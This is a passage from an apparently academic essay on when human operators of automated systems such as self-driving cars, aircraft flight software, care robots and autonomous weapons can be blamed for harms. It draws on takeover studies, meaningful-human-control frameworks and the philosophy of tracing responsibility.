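The harder case is an operator who does everything Uber asked, with her phone off and her eyes on the road, but whose mind wanders for three seconds as someone steps out. She would have had as much time to react as Vasquez and might also have failed to use it, but she would deserve far less blame. Uber would have little more excuse than it had in Tempe, because it would still have relied on one person never losing concentration.

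## What the operator must understand in order to intervene

An operator who always watches the road can still fail to prevent a crash because she misunderstands what she sees. If her car slows down on a road that looks empty, she has to decide whether its sensors detected something she missed or its software made a mistake. Opacity is the difficulty of understanding or predicting what a system is doing, why it is doing it, or when it will fail.

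### What, why and when

An operator must first know what the system is doing, and especially which parts of the task it has left to her. A driver may believe that her car is steering when it is only controlling its speed, an error researchers call mode confusion. This undermines her control because she sees no reason to turn the wheel at a bend, and the car goes straight on.

*Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 20 drivers on public roads around San Francisco. Their Volvo had a Level 2 mode, which the driver had to supervise, and an apparent Level 4 mode for dense traffic, in which a person hidden in the back seat drove the car. Although the researchers had explained the modes beforehand, both in writing and aloud, only two drivers correctly understood who was responsible in each mode after about 90 minutes on the road.

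That result is less worrying than it seems, because most of the drivers erred on the safe side by feeling responsible in both modes. Some said that a driver is always responsible for her car, which is more a moral opinion than a misunderstanding of the system. But others felt less responsible in the Level 2 mode because the steering worked so well, and until an alarm sounded, many overlooked the icon that signaled them to hold the wheel.

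A driver may also know what the system is doing but not why. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, describe a car that issues a transition demand as it approaches a sharp bend in thin fog. The car can handle the fog but not the bend. The driver sees both and can't tell which prompted the demand, so although she knows she has to act, she may hesitate over whether to steer or brake first.

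An operator must know the limits of the system's competence to be able to intervene before anything goes wrong. A driver who knows that her car cannot take tight bends can take over when she sees the road sign. At 80 km/h, a sign 150 metres before the bend gives her nearly seven seconds. Without that knowledge, she has to wait for an alarm or, if none comes, for the car to leave its lane. Similarly, Jacinta could have driven down the shaded street herself if she had known how striped shadows affected the sensors.

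### Two ways in which ignorance excuses

Ignorance can excuse an operator directly, under the knowledge condition, or indirectly, by taking away her control.

Suppose a carer sees the lifting robot starting to hurt Tom. Two buttons are within reach. One releases him and the other tightens the robot's grip, but the labels have worn off and nobody has told her which is which. She foresees the injury and has time to press either button, but she has no good reason to choose one over the other. If she guesses correctly, Tom is released by luck, and it would be odd to say that she had the situation under control.

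Ignorance removes control in this way only if the right response depended on the missing fact. Jacinta did not know why the car had detected the child so late, but she didn't need to, because anyone who sees a child in front of a moving car should brake. Her excuse is that she had too little time. An operator who excuses herself because the system was opaque should therefore be able to say what she would have done differently had she understood it.

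This also suggests that an operator needs to understand little about a machine if one of its actions is always safe. A lifting robot might have such an action if its designers made it hold still and then slowly lower the resident whenever anyone pressed a button. A car on a motorway has none, because even stopping can be dangerous.

### When acting and waiting both look reasonable

Porter warns that stepping in can make things worse, as do Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. An operator who doesn't understand the system may therefore have no clearly safe choice.

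Suppose a car is driving itself along a two-lane road in fog while the driver watches. It begins to move towards the middle of the road. It may be steering round a broken-down van that its radar has detected but she cannot see. Or its software may have misclassified a line of fresh tar as the lane marking, in which case it is heading into the path of oncoming traffic. If she waits and the software is wrong, she may have a head-on collision. If she steers back and the software is right, she may hit the van. Braking hard might avoid both, unless there is another car close behind her in the fog.

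Let *q* be the probability that the software is wrong when the car moves over like this. Suppose that waiting when it is wrong leads to a crash half the time, that steering back when it is right leads to a crash one time in ten, that the correct choice always avoids a crash, and that all the crashes are equally bad. Steering back is then the safer policy only if:

*0.5q > 0.1(1 − q)*

Steering back leads to fewer crashes than waiting when the software is wrong in more than one case in six. If it is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, always waiting leads to 5 crashes and always steering back leads to 9. If it is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, waiting leads to 10 crashes and steering back to 8. The driver has no idea which figure is closer to the truth and has a second or two to decide, so a crash would not show that she chose unreasonably, whether she waited or steered back.

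The same calculation explains why Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin expect interventions to become more dangerous as cars improve. As *q* falls, waiting becomes the better policy. Yet in each of the remaining failures, the driver could have prevented the crash by steering back. She therefore had strict regulative control, and she used it sensibly by not steering.

### What the designers cannot tell her

A picture of the van on the windscreen would have given the operator the information she needed. Designers cannot always provide such information, either at the time or in a manual beforehand, because they do not fully know it themselves.

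*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli, Porter and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and the specification from which they build it. A designer may intend a car to drive carefully near children. To specify this, she has to define "near" and "carefully" for every street the car might use, including streets that will change after she has finished. The paper traces the gap partly to such unpredictable surroundings and partly to the complexity of the system itself. The gap also arises because designers are handing over decisions that used to depend on human judgement, which nobody had needed to write down.

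A machine learning system can learn from examples without a written rule, but its designers then have to show that what it learned matches what they meant. Burton and colleagues give the example of software that assigns an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it might assign 26 per cent to a pedestrian and 67 per cent to a road sign. If engineers cannot explain that change, they cannot warn a driver when to expect it.

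Narrowing the conditions in which a system operates makes its limits easier to state. Burton and colleagues mention confining Level 3 systems to certain stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking. This makes the car less useful, but it gives the driver a rule they can remember instead of a boundary nobody can describe. Some failures will still occur within the permitted conditions. No training course would have warned a carer about lawnmowers, because the robot's reaction to the noise was emergent.

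### What Boeing did not tell its pilots

An operator may not know things about a system that someone else could know. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in principle, because nobody can understand them, from systems that are opaque in practice to people who lack the necessary skill or time. A system can also be opaque to its operator because nobody has told her about it.

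Boeing's manuals for 737 MAX pilots did not describe MCAS, a function in the flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS was not a learning system, and an engineer could have explained it in a paragraph. But Boeing expected pilots to treat any MCAS malfunction as a fault they already knew, in which the stabiliser on the tail moves by itself, and to follow the existing procedure of cutting off power to the stabiliser's motor.

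On 29 October 2018, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots faced a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings while the nose kept dropping. They knew they were in danger, but their excuse is that they did not know why the nose was dropping, which made it much harder to tell which of several problems to deal with first.

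Another crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft the previous day. They cut off power to the motor, reportedly with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, and landed safely. They had not been trained on MCAS either, so it was possible to intervene successfully without that information. But without it, success depended much more on luck, and perhaps on having an extra person with time to think.

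Pilots had received instructions about the fault by 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The crew cut off power to the stabiliser's motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They knew more about the fault than the Lion Air pilots had, but they no longer had a workable way to use that knowledge.

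The semantic gap partly excuses designers for an operator's ignorance. Boeing did not have this excuse for leaving MCAS out of the manuals, because its engineers knew what the software was meant to do.

### Explanations at the speed of a takeover

Even when designers can explain what is happening, the operator may not have time to listen. Matsuo and colleagues tested this with 45 young drivers in a simulator. The car could not handle bends with a radius below 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres, and all the drivers read a manual that gave both limits. They then drove 13 stretches of road with different combinations of bends and fog.

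One group heard only "Take over!" when the car reached a limit. Another group also heard the cause, as in "Sharp curve, take over!" A third group heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, an explanation of why the curve or fog was a problem. The explanation came afterward because it lasted ten seconds, which was all the time drivers had to take over.

On the fourteenth stretch, the car approached a sharp bend in clear weather without issuing a demand to take over. If the driver did nothing, it would switch itself off and hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Afterwards, the drivers took a test on which of the earlier conditions the car could handle.

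| What the drivers had heard | Median test score (out of 13) | Took over before the system switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Demand and cause | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Demand, cause and later explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

A person who answered "no" to every question would have scored 8, so drivers who had only the manual and the bare demand had typically learned very little. Hearing the cause improved drivers' knowledge but hardly changed what they did. The later explanation seems to have reduced crashes, although the groups were small. If it had no effect, a difference as large as six crashes versus one would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

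The experiment's conditions also favored the drivers. The failure came straight after 13 practice runs, the drivers had nothing else to do while the car drove, and road signs showed how sharp each bend was. Jacinta would have had no sign to warn her that the shadows were a problem. The result supports using explanations for teaching, but it does not show that they help someone in the middle of an emergency.

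Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, tried to give drivers an explanation during the takeover by projecting it onto their view of the road. In one version, a request to take over appeared immediately, the reason after 1.5 seconds, and the recommended manoeuvre after 3 seconds, with 7 seconds available in total. Participants' eyes moved less than when everything appeared at once, which may mean that they found the display easier to take in or, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that there was less to look at. The 21 participants watched videos and did not take control of anything.

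The timing is a problem even if the display works as intended. Drivers who have seven seconds to take over typically do so after about three, so many would start to act before the recommended manoeuvre appeared. Jacinta had 1.5 seconds, so she would have received only the instruction to take over. An explanation may also be wrong because, as Porter points out, techniques for explaining machine learning only approximate the system's logic. A plausible but false explanation could be worse than none, because the operator would act on it with confidence.

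### Getting to know a machine

If there is no time to explain a system during an emergency, the operator must already understand it. Wood and Rebera think much of this understanding can be trained intuition. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who picks up on subtle cues and can often tell what the animal is about to do without being able to say how. An operator can "get to know" an opaque system in the same way, learning what it can do and how to recognise when it is close to its limits. In their view, technical explanations can help with this familiarity but cannot replace it.

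Intuition has the advantage of speed. The safety drivers who learned to brake early because they distrusted the software relied on something like it. But Wood and Rebera are mainly concerned with military commanders deciding whether to deploy a system, and a commander usually has more time than a driver who has to take the wheel.

Ordinary operators may have trouble acquiring this skill. A handler sees her animal misbehave often enough to learn the signs, but the owner of a reliable car may never see a dangerous failure before the one in which she must intervene. Some failures give no sign. The system may also change. Wood and Rebera note that developers can retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. A driver who has spent a year learning how her car behaves may find that an overnight update has changed it. Simulators could let operators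 practise on rare failures, but only on those that somebody has thought of.

Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They advise people who only partly understand a system to restrict where and when they use it. For example, a driver could use the automation only on motorways in good weather. She can decide this before setting off, when she doesn't have to react quickly.

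### When ignorance is the operator's own fault

Ignorance may still excuse an operator who skipped her training, but only if the training wouldn't have taught her what she needed to know. If a safety driver skips a session that covered fog and snow but not striped shade, attending wouldn't have taught her anything about shade. She deserves criticism for skipping the session, but skipping it doesn't make her blameworthy for failing to foresee how the shadows would affect the car.

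An operator who was told the system's limits but did not take them in is harder to judge. All the drivers in Matsuo's study had read the limits, and Novakazi and colleagues had explained the modes to their participants twice. If most people who receive the same information remain confused, one operator's confusion is weak evidence that she was careless. A manufacturer therefore cannot make its customers culpable merely by printing a warning in a manual. It has a better case for blaming them if the limit is simple and the car repeats it whenever it matters.

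Ignoring a known limit is usually worse than failing to learn it. A driver might know that her car cannot recognise lanes in thick fog and let it drive in those conditions anyway. She does not know when it will fail or whom it will hit, but this hardly excuses her, since she knew what sort of accident to expect.

Between these cases, Porter finds it unclear how much ignorance counts as negligence, and she observes that even regulators struggle to estimate the risks of such complex systems. Wood and Rebera offer a minimum standard: a person should deploy an opaque system only if she has some understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. A car owner can meet this standard without being able to explain a neural network, by learning the system's published limits and bearing in mind that there may be others. If she doesn't know whether she has to watch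 the road while the car drives itself, she should find out before using that feature.

An employee may recognise that she does not understand a system and still have little choice about using it. Suppose a care home gives its staff a ten-minute demonstration of a lifting robot. A carer asks for more training, and her manager tells her to get on with her work. She has done what she reasonably could to learn, so if she later presses the wrong button, the manager is more to blame for her ignorance than she is.

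## Meaningful human control as a test of the operator's role

The carer whose manager refused her more training was in a bad position before anything went wrong. We can criticise a job like hers without waiting for someone to get hurt or deciding whether any particular carer is to blame. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to do this systematically, using the idea of meaningful human control. This standard applies to the whole system, which includes the machine, the people who design and operate it, and the rules they follow.

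The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. By 2015, campaigners and several governments were saying that humans must keep such control over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what it meant. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one by adapting guidance control to systems made up of people and machines. Their account consists of two necessary conditions.

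### The tracking condition and the tracing condition

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. Similarly, a weapon that holds its fire near children responds to their presence only if it would have behaved differently without them.

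A system can have a good record and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A car that stops for every child-sized dummy on a test track might likewise depend on the even light there, and fail to stop for a child on a street with striped shadows.

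The system has to respond on enough occasions, though not all, and how many are enough depends on what people use it for. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane may keep it away from them.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly blame her for those effects. This condition differs from the related idea of tracing, which grounds responsibility for a later event in an earlier choice.

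One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Everyone means well, and the programmers have the necessary knowledge, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the system fails the condition and leaves a responsibility gap.

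### How a system can pass without its operator

Neither condition has to involve the operator. The relevant reasons may belong to designers or lawmakers, and sometimes these should override the operator's. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, give the example of a driver who wants to ignore a stop sign because he is in a hurry to get home. We hope an automated car would stop anyway. An engineer could meet the tracing condition on her own, so a driverless shuttle might be under meaningful human control even if nobody on board could operate it.

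The same is true of weapons. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that nobody needs to approve each attack if the commander who deploys the weapon has followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can have control from a distance, but doubt that commanders now understand autonomous weapons well enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying one. It includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it will be used, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could hack it.

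If a commander understands all this and accepts responsibility for the attack, and the weapon responds to her reasons, the system passes the test. It would still pass if it also had a supervisor with a second and a half to veto each attack, so passing doesn't show whether the supervisor controlled anything.

A system can pass the test even when someone uses it to commit a crime. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and deliberately uses it in a crowded town, the weapon is still responding to her reasons, although they are bad. The two conditions are meant to determine only whether humans are in control.

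### Scoring Jacinta's role

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe a way to score a system on the tracing condition, called an evaluation cascade. An assessor rates four aspects of the system on a six-point scale, where 5 is the highest rating:

- **A:** whether anyone or anything exerts operational control, which is the physical work of steering, braking and accelerating
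- **B:** how far a human is involved
- **C:** how well that human understands the system and can use it
- **D:** how well she understands her own moral responsibility for it

The assessor rates each agent on an aspect and keeps the best rating. The score after each aspect is the lower of that rating and the previous score, so it can never rise, and the score after aspect D is final. In one worked case, a car that could drive itself or let a human drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2 out of 5. It was easy to establish that something was steering the car, but much harder to find anyone who understood both the car and their responsibility for it.

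We can use the same procedure to assess one person's role. Suppose an assessor gives Jacinta 3 for operational control, because she drives part of each journey and can take the wheel during the rest. She gets 4 for involvement, because she sits in the driver's seat with a duty to respond. She gets only 1 for understanding and skill, because she does not know how shadows affect the sensors and has never practised a sudden takeover. She gets 4 for awareness, because she knows that others will hold her answerable. The table also includes an engineer who understands the car well but thinks that accidents are the user's problem. All the ratings are invented.

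| Aspect | Jacinta's rating | Jacinta's score so far | Engineer's rating | Best rating | System's score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 (the software) | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding and skill | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: awareness of responsibility | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Jacinta's score falls to 1 at C, and later ratings cannot raise it. A letter from the manufacturer reminding her that she is responsible might raise her rating for D to 5, but her final score would still be 1. Training, or a car that gave her more warning, might raise her final score.

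The system as a whole scores 4, which is too high because the tracing condition requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The engineer has the first and Jacinta has the second, but nobody has both, as with the programmers and the commanders. An assessor could avoid this mistake by first taking the lower of each person's ratings for C and D, which is 1 for both Jacinta and the engineer. Santoni de Sio and colleagues may intend the assessor to rate the same person on both aspects, but keeping the best rating for each aspect does not ensure this.

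The low rating for understanding is realistic. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. The examiners did not want a driver's key task to be monitoring an automated system, and doubted that driving lessons could prepare people for it.

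Jacinta's score of 1 shows that her role is badly designed. It does not show that she had too little control to be responsible on the day the child ran out, because Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that how much control responsibility requires is beyond the scope of the theory.

### Control on paper

Calvert and colleagues applied the two conditions to three crashes. One was Uber's in Tempe. In the other two, Teslas using Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer in Florida in 2016 and a parked police car in California in 2018. Each car was steering and controlling its speed, and its driver was supposed to intervene if it failed.

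Calvert and colleagues found no gap in control when they looked only at who is supposed to be operating the car. The automation has operational control until it can't cope, and then the driver has it. But the car can pass control back "regardless if the driver is ready or not", and the driver may be unable to do what her role requires. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, define operational control as the ability to interact with a vehicle's controls, and cite takeover times of between 2 and 26 seconds. By that definition, a driver who needs 26 seconds has operational control throughout, even during a crash, because she can reach the pedals just as well as a driver who needs 2.

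Calvert and colleagues conclude that all three systems failed both conditions. The cars did not brake or swerve as people would have wanted. The drivers could not monitor them properly, and the manufacturers, who knew the limits of their systems, used disclaimers to protect themselves from blame.

The general finding is convincing, but the crashes provide only part of the evidence for it. At the time of writing, Calvert and colleagues did not know what state either Tesla driver had been in. They inferred that the drivers were unable to do their job from research on how badly people monitor automation. That inference is weakest for Rafaela Vasquez, who kept looking back at the road and so could have watched it much better than she did. Calvert and colleagues also inferred from one failure to brake that each system failed the tracking condition, although the condition requires only that a system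 respond on enough occasions. Showing that a car fails the condition requires knowing how it behaves in many similar situations.

### Feeling in control

One possible way to find out whether a role gives people enough control is to ask them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' answers with how they drove under two ways of dividing the steering between driver and machine. Under haptic shared control, both steer at the same time, and the driver feels the machine's force through the wheel. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The machine stops steering when the driver pushes the wheel hard enough, then gradually takes over again about a second after she stops pushing.

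The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and recruited around the university in Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car travelled at a constant 50 km/h on a two-lane country road, and they could not brake or accelerate. On each run they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding five oncoming ones. They first drove manually, then four times under each type of shared steering. On every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened.

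After each run, the drivers rated several statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible. The simulator recorded measures such as how quickly they reacted, how hard they turned the wheel, and how close they came to a collision.

Under haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, used less force and kept further from a collision. They also seemed to feel more in control, although George and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory. The difference in reaction times may be partly due to measurement, because the researchers used different signs to detect a driver's first response in each mode.

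The recorded behaviour was a poor guide to what drivers felt. George and colleagues predicted 15 relations between the measurements and the ratings but confirmed only one, which was that the more the driver and the machine pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. The machine was following a fixed path and had no understanding of the driver. A driver may therefore get the impression that a car is responding to her reasons just because its steering doesn't resist her, so her impression is weak evidence that the system meets the tracking condition.

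None of the five measurements expected to go with a sense of control did so as predicted. Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of the prediction. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. They doubt that overconfidence explains the result, because drivers under haptic shared control felt more in control and reacted faster. But their analysis already adjusts for the type of control, so overconfident drivers within each type may still have reacted late. The result may also be due to chance. If none of the 15 relations existed and the tests were independent, at least one would still look this strong about one time in five.

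Drivers reported feeling highly responsible under both types of control. The researchers had told them to intervene whenever the car behaved unsafely, and that instruction seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, although it did not make them any more able to intervene. George and colleagues warn that people can feel in control when they have little real power over what happens. A company therefore could not show that its operators have enough control by reporting that they feel responsible.

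In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), Suryana tries to build the tracking condition into the car. Suryana interviewed experts about the reasons that should influence a car's manoeuvres, such as overtaking a cyclist, and translated those reasons into a form software can use. An extra layer of software scores the car's possible paths against these reasons, so engineers do not have to replace the existing controls.

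Suryana concludes that recorded behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but cannot by itself establish whether a system meets the tracing condition. For example, a car's data after a crash might show that the driver braked 1.9 seconds after the demand, but not whether she understood it or knew that others would hold her answerable.

Suryana also argues that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Some drivers in the simulator reported feeling less responsible on quiet, straight stretches of road. If this is right, the safer a car feels, the harder it will be for its driver to keep meeting the second part of the tracing condition.

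### The operator's causal share

Instead of asking operators how much control they felt, one can calculate how much the outcome depends on what they do. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have proposed measuring human responsibility with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. A simple measure of this kind can describe the weapon supervisor who sees a green light for a good target and a red one for a doubtful target. If *Z* is whether the weapon attacks and *L* is the colour of the light, her share in the outcome is:

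*H(Z | L) / H(Z)*

The denominator is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain we are about it. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the colour of the light. The supervisor's share is 0 if knowing the colour removes all our uncertainty about the outcome, and 1 if it removes none.

Suppose the weapon finds 100 targets, and the light is green for 80 of them and red for 20. If the supervisor reflexively vetoes every red target and no green ones, the colour determines the outcome and her share is 0. Now suppose she has time to study the targets and also vetoes 10 of the green ones, so the weapon makes 70 attacks. The uncertainty about whether it attacks a given target is 0.88 bits before we know the colour and 0.43 bits after. Her share is the second figure divided by the first, or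 about 0.49.

A designer could use this measure to check whether a human in the loop makes any difference. A share near 0 would indicate that the supervisor merely repeats the software's output. However, the measure captures causal contribution, which is different from moral responsibility.

First, the formula leaves out the supervisor's reasons. Her share would still be 0.49 if she had chosen the 10 green targets by rolling dice. The formula also depends on what she does rather than what she could do. If she distrusted the weapon and vetoed all 100 attacks, she would have prevented every attack, but there would be no uncertainty about the outcome and the formula would give 0 divided by 0.

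A low share does not excuse an operator either. If a safety driver watches a film for the whole journey, the software alone determines when the car brakes, so her share in its braking is 0. An attentive driver who sometimes braked before the software would have a larger share. The driver watching the film has reduced her causal contribution by neglecting her job, and we would blame her for that neglect.

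The measure also describes a pattern over many targets, so we can't infer from it what the supervisor could have done about the clinic. She may have a share of 0.49 over 100 targets and still have had no way to recognise the clinic.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Almost anyone connected with a system can meet the Delft conditions, but Sterz and colleagues (2024) concentrate on the person who oversees it. For her oversight to be effective, they require her to have causal power (she can affect what the system does), epistemic access (she knows the relevant facts), self-control (she governs her own behaviour) and fitting intentions (she wants to do what the role is for).

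These conditions cover most of what a usable power to intervene requires. The weapon supervisor had causal power, since her button worked, but too little epistemic access. The carer whose stop button is locked away may see exactly what the robot is doing to Tom but lacks causal power. A driver who keeps giving in to the habit of checking her phone has a problem with self-control. A driver who sees a cyclist and doesn't care whether the car hits him lacks fitting intentions.

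All four people are a problem for a designer because none of them will reliably prevent harm, but they differ a great deal in how much blame they deserve. The supervisor and the carer have an excuse, unless they are at fault for lacking knowledge or power. The indifferent driver has no excuse, and her intentions are a reason to blame her more. Poor self-control may excuse someone who nods off at the end of a double shift she could not refuse, but usually not someone who likes looking at her phone.

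Treating the conditions for effective oversight as conditions for moral responsibility would therefore be a mistake, because an operator could then escape responsibility by not caring. Causal power and epistemic access are close to the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility, but we can fairly demand fitting intentions of a person who already has enough control and knowledge.

The two approaches can also give different results for the same system. A driverless shuttle with a well-informed and conscientious engineer may meet the Delft conditions even though the attendant on board has no useful power to intervene. That is acceptable if the shuttle is safe without the attendant, but if its safety case assumes that the attendant will stop it in an emergency, the system has a serious flaw and the attendant may only be there to take the blame.

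### From the role to one incident

An operator can fail in a well-designed role without being at fault. Suppose attentive operators can prevent a crash in 95% of emergencies, operators are attentive 90% of the time, and inattentive operators never prevent a crash. In 1,000 emergencies, 50 crashes will be unavoidable and inattention will cause another 95. No operator could have prevented about a third of these 145 crashes. The role would pass a fairly demanding test of meaningful human control, but an investigator who blamed the operator for every crash would be wrong in about a third of cases.

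A badly designed role also does not automatically excuse the operator. If attentive operators can prevent only 30 of every 100 crashes, she may still have faced one of those 30 and ignored the danger. Judging her requires knowing when the danger became visible, how much time she had, where she was looking and what she had been told. The investigators in Tempe had data on most of these.

When investigators lack such evidence, a test of the role can still affect how confident they should be that she was careless. If most attentive people would have failed in her position, investigators should hesitate to infer carelessness from the crash. The test is much more useful for judging whoever designed the role. An employer who knows that attentive operators can prevent only 30 crashes in 100, and relies on them anyway, is accountable for the other 70 even if every operator was watching the road.

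## Whether earlier choices make the operator responsible

An employer may decide, long before any crash, to rely on operators to prevent crashes that they mostly can't prevent. Operators make decisions in advance too. Jacinta chose to let the car drive, and a safety driver chose to take the job. We may be able to hold someone responsible for a harm by tracing it back to such a choice, even if she had no control when the danger came.

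The standard example is a drunk driver who hits a child. At that moment he is barely controlling the car and may hardly know what he is doing. But he chose to drink and then to drive, so his condition does not excuse him. Porter points out that he is responsible for his loss of control in two ways, because he caused it by drinking and then drove despite it. She thinks both apply to people who use autonomous systems. Jacinta gave up control when she switched on the automation, and she let the car set off even though she might not be able to take over in time.

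The drunk driver is an easy case because he could have foreseen that he might hit someone, and because driving drunk was wrong whether or not he hit anyone. Suppose somebody spikes a guest's drink, and the guest starts driving home before he notices anything wrong. He loses control just as completely, but he made no earlier choice that we could blame him for. An operator's earlier choice can therefore make her blameworthy only if it was wrong and she met the control and knowledge conditions when she made it.

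### What the operator chose

Like nearly every user, Jacinta chose to switch the system on. She did so freely, but she used the car as its makers intended, on a street where it was approved to drive. If it drove more safely than she would have, she exposed the child to less risk than if she had driven herself. The drunk driver, by contrast, gave up control in a way that made the street more dangerous. Tracing may show that Jacinta has to answer for her choice, but the comparison with drunk driving gives no reason to blame her for it.

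Using a system outside its approved conditions is much more like drunk driving. Suppose a car is approved to drive itself only on motorways, but its owner lets it drive through a town, where it fails to recognise a cyclist and hits him. She had full control when she made that choice, and she knew or should have known why the limit existed. Porter counts deliberate misuse of this kind as plainly blameworthy. But the harm has to come from the danger the limit was meant to prevent. If the car is waiting at a red light and a cyclist rides into the back of it, the owner has still done something wrong, but his injury didn't come from that danger.

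An operator may pick up a phone only moments before the harm, as when the safety driver in Tempe looked down six seconds before the impact. Tracing responsibility to that choice means going back only a few seconds. The operator controls where she looks, and she is there because someone might step into the road. Looking up too late to brake excuses her no more than slow reactions excuse the drunk driver.

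A safety driver's only choice about the automation may have been to accept the job. She may have made it a year before the accident, when her employer had not yet planned the route or written the current software. Accepting was normally not wrong, and she could have foreseen very little of what would happen.

### How much she could foresee

In 2005, Manuel Vargas objected that tracing often leads back to a choice whose results the person could not reasonably have foreseen. In his best-known example, a teenager called Jeff sets out to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. He succeeds, and rudeness becomes second nature. Years later, as a manager, he has to dismiss some employees and does it with casual cruelty. Most people would hold him responsible. But if his responsibility has to come from the choice that shaped his character, that choice seems to fail the knowledge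 condition, because as a teenager he could not reasonably have foreseen the dismissals.

Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that this describes the outcome too precisely. Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and that is enough to make him responsible for treating these particular people badly. The drunk driver does not have to foresee which child he will hit, either. They also argue that Jeff may be directly responsible for how he behaves as a manager, in which case we don't need to trace his responsibility back to an earlier choice.

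Their reply helps justify tracing in many operator cases. Jacinta did not know about the shadows, but she could have foreseen that the car might one day hit a pedestrian before she could stop it. But every motorist can foresee the same about her own driving. If broad foresight and a free choice to set off were enough for blame, we would have to blame a careful driver who hits a child nobody could have seen. Describing the harm broadly makes the knowledge condition easier to meet, but it does not show that the choice was bad.

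The size of the risk matters too. If self-driving cars have one injury accident every two million kilometres, the chance of one on a five-kilometre trip to the supermarket is 1 in 400,000. Foreseeing such a small chance gives Jacinta little reason to stay at home. If drinking makes an accident twenty times as likely, the chance is still only 1 in 20,000, but the driver could avoid the extra risk by calling a taxi, and he has no good reason to impose it on anyone.

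Vargas's objection is most damaging when the earlier choice was to accept a job. A new safety driver can foresee that test cars sometimes crash and that people who monitor them get tired. But when she signs the contract, all she can do about such a general danger is turn the job down, which is a lot to ask of someone whose presence is supposed to make the cars safer.

### Delegating to a machine

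Porter thinks that responsibility can trace back to the operator even for a harm the operator could not have foreseen. She argues that people delegate to autonomous systems rather than just using them, an idea she takes from Di Nucci, who distinguishes cooking, even with many gadgets, from having someone cook for you. A washing machine works unattended, but its makers and its owner have settled in advance what it will do. Much of what a self-driving car does is settled only on the road, where a human driver would need judgement. Porter claims only that the car takes over a task in which a human would have to make decisions, not that the car really makes them.

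People who delegate a task expect to lose control over how it goes. If Porter's boss asks her to arrange a meeting, the boss no longer controls which room she picks. It would be odd for the boss to offer this as an excuse, since not having to choose the room was the point of asking. Similarly, Jacinta gave up control of the driving because she wanted the car to do it.

Porter calls the person who delegates the principal, and thinks three features of delegation make the results attributable to her:

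- **Instigation:** she deliberately starts the task.
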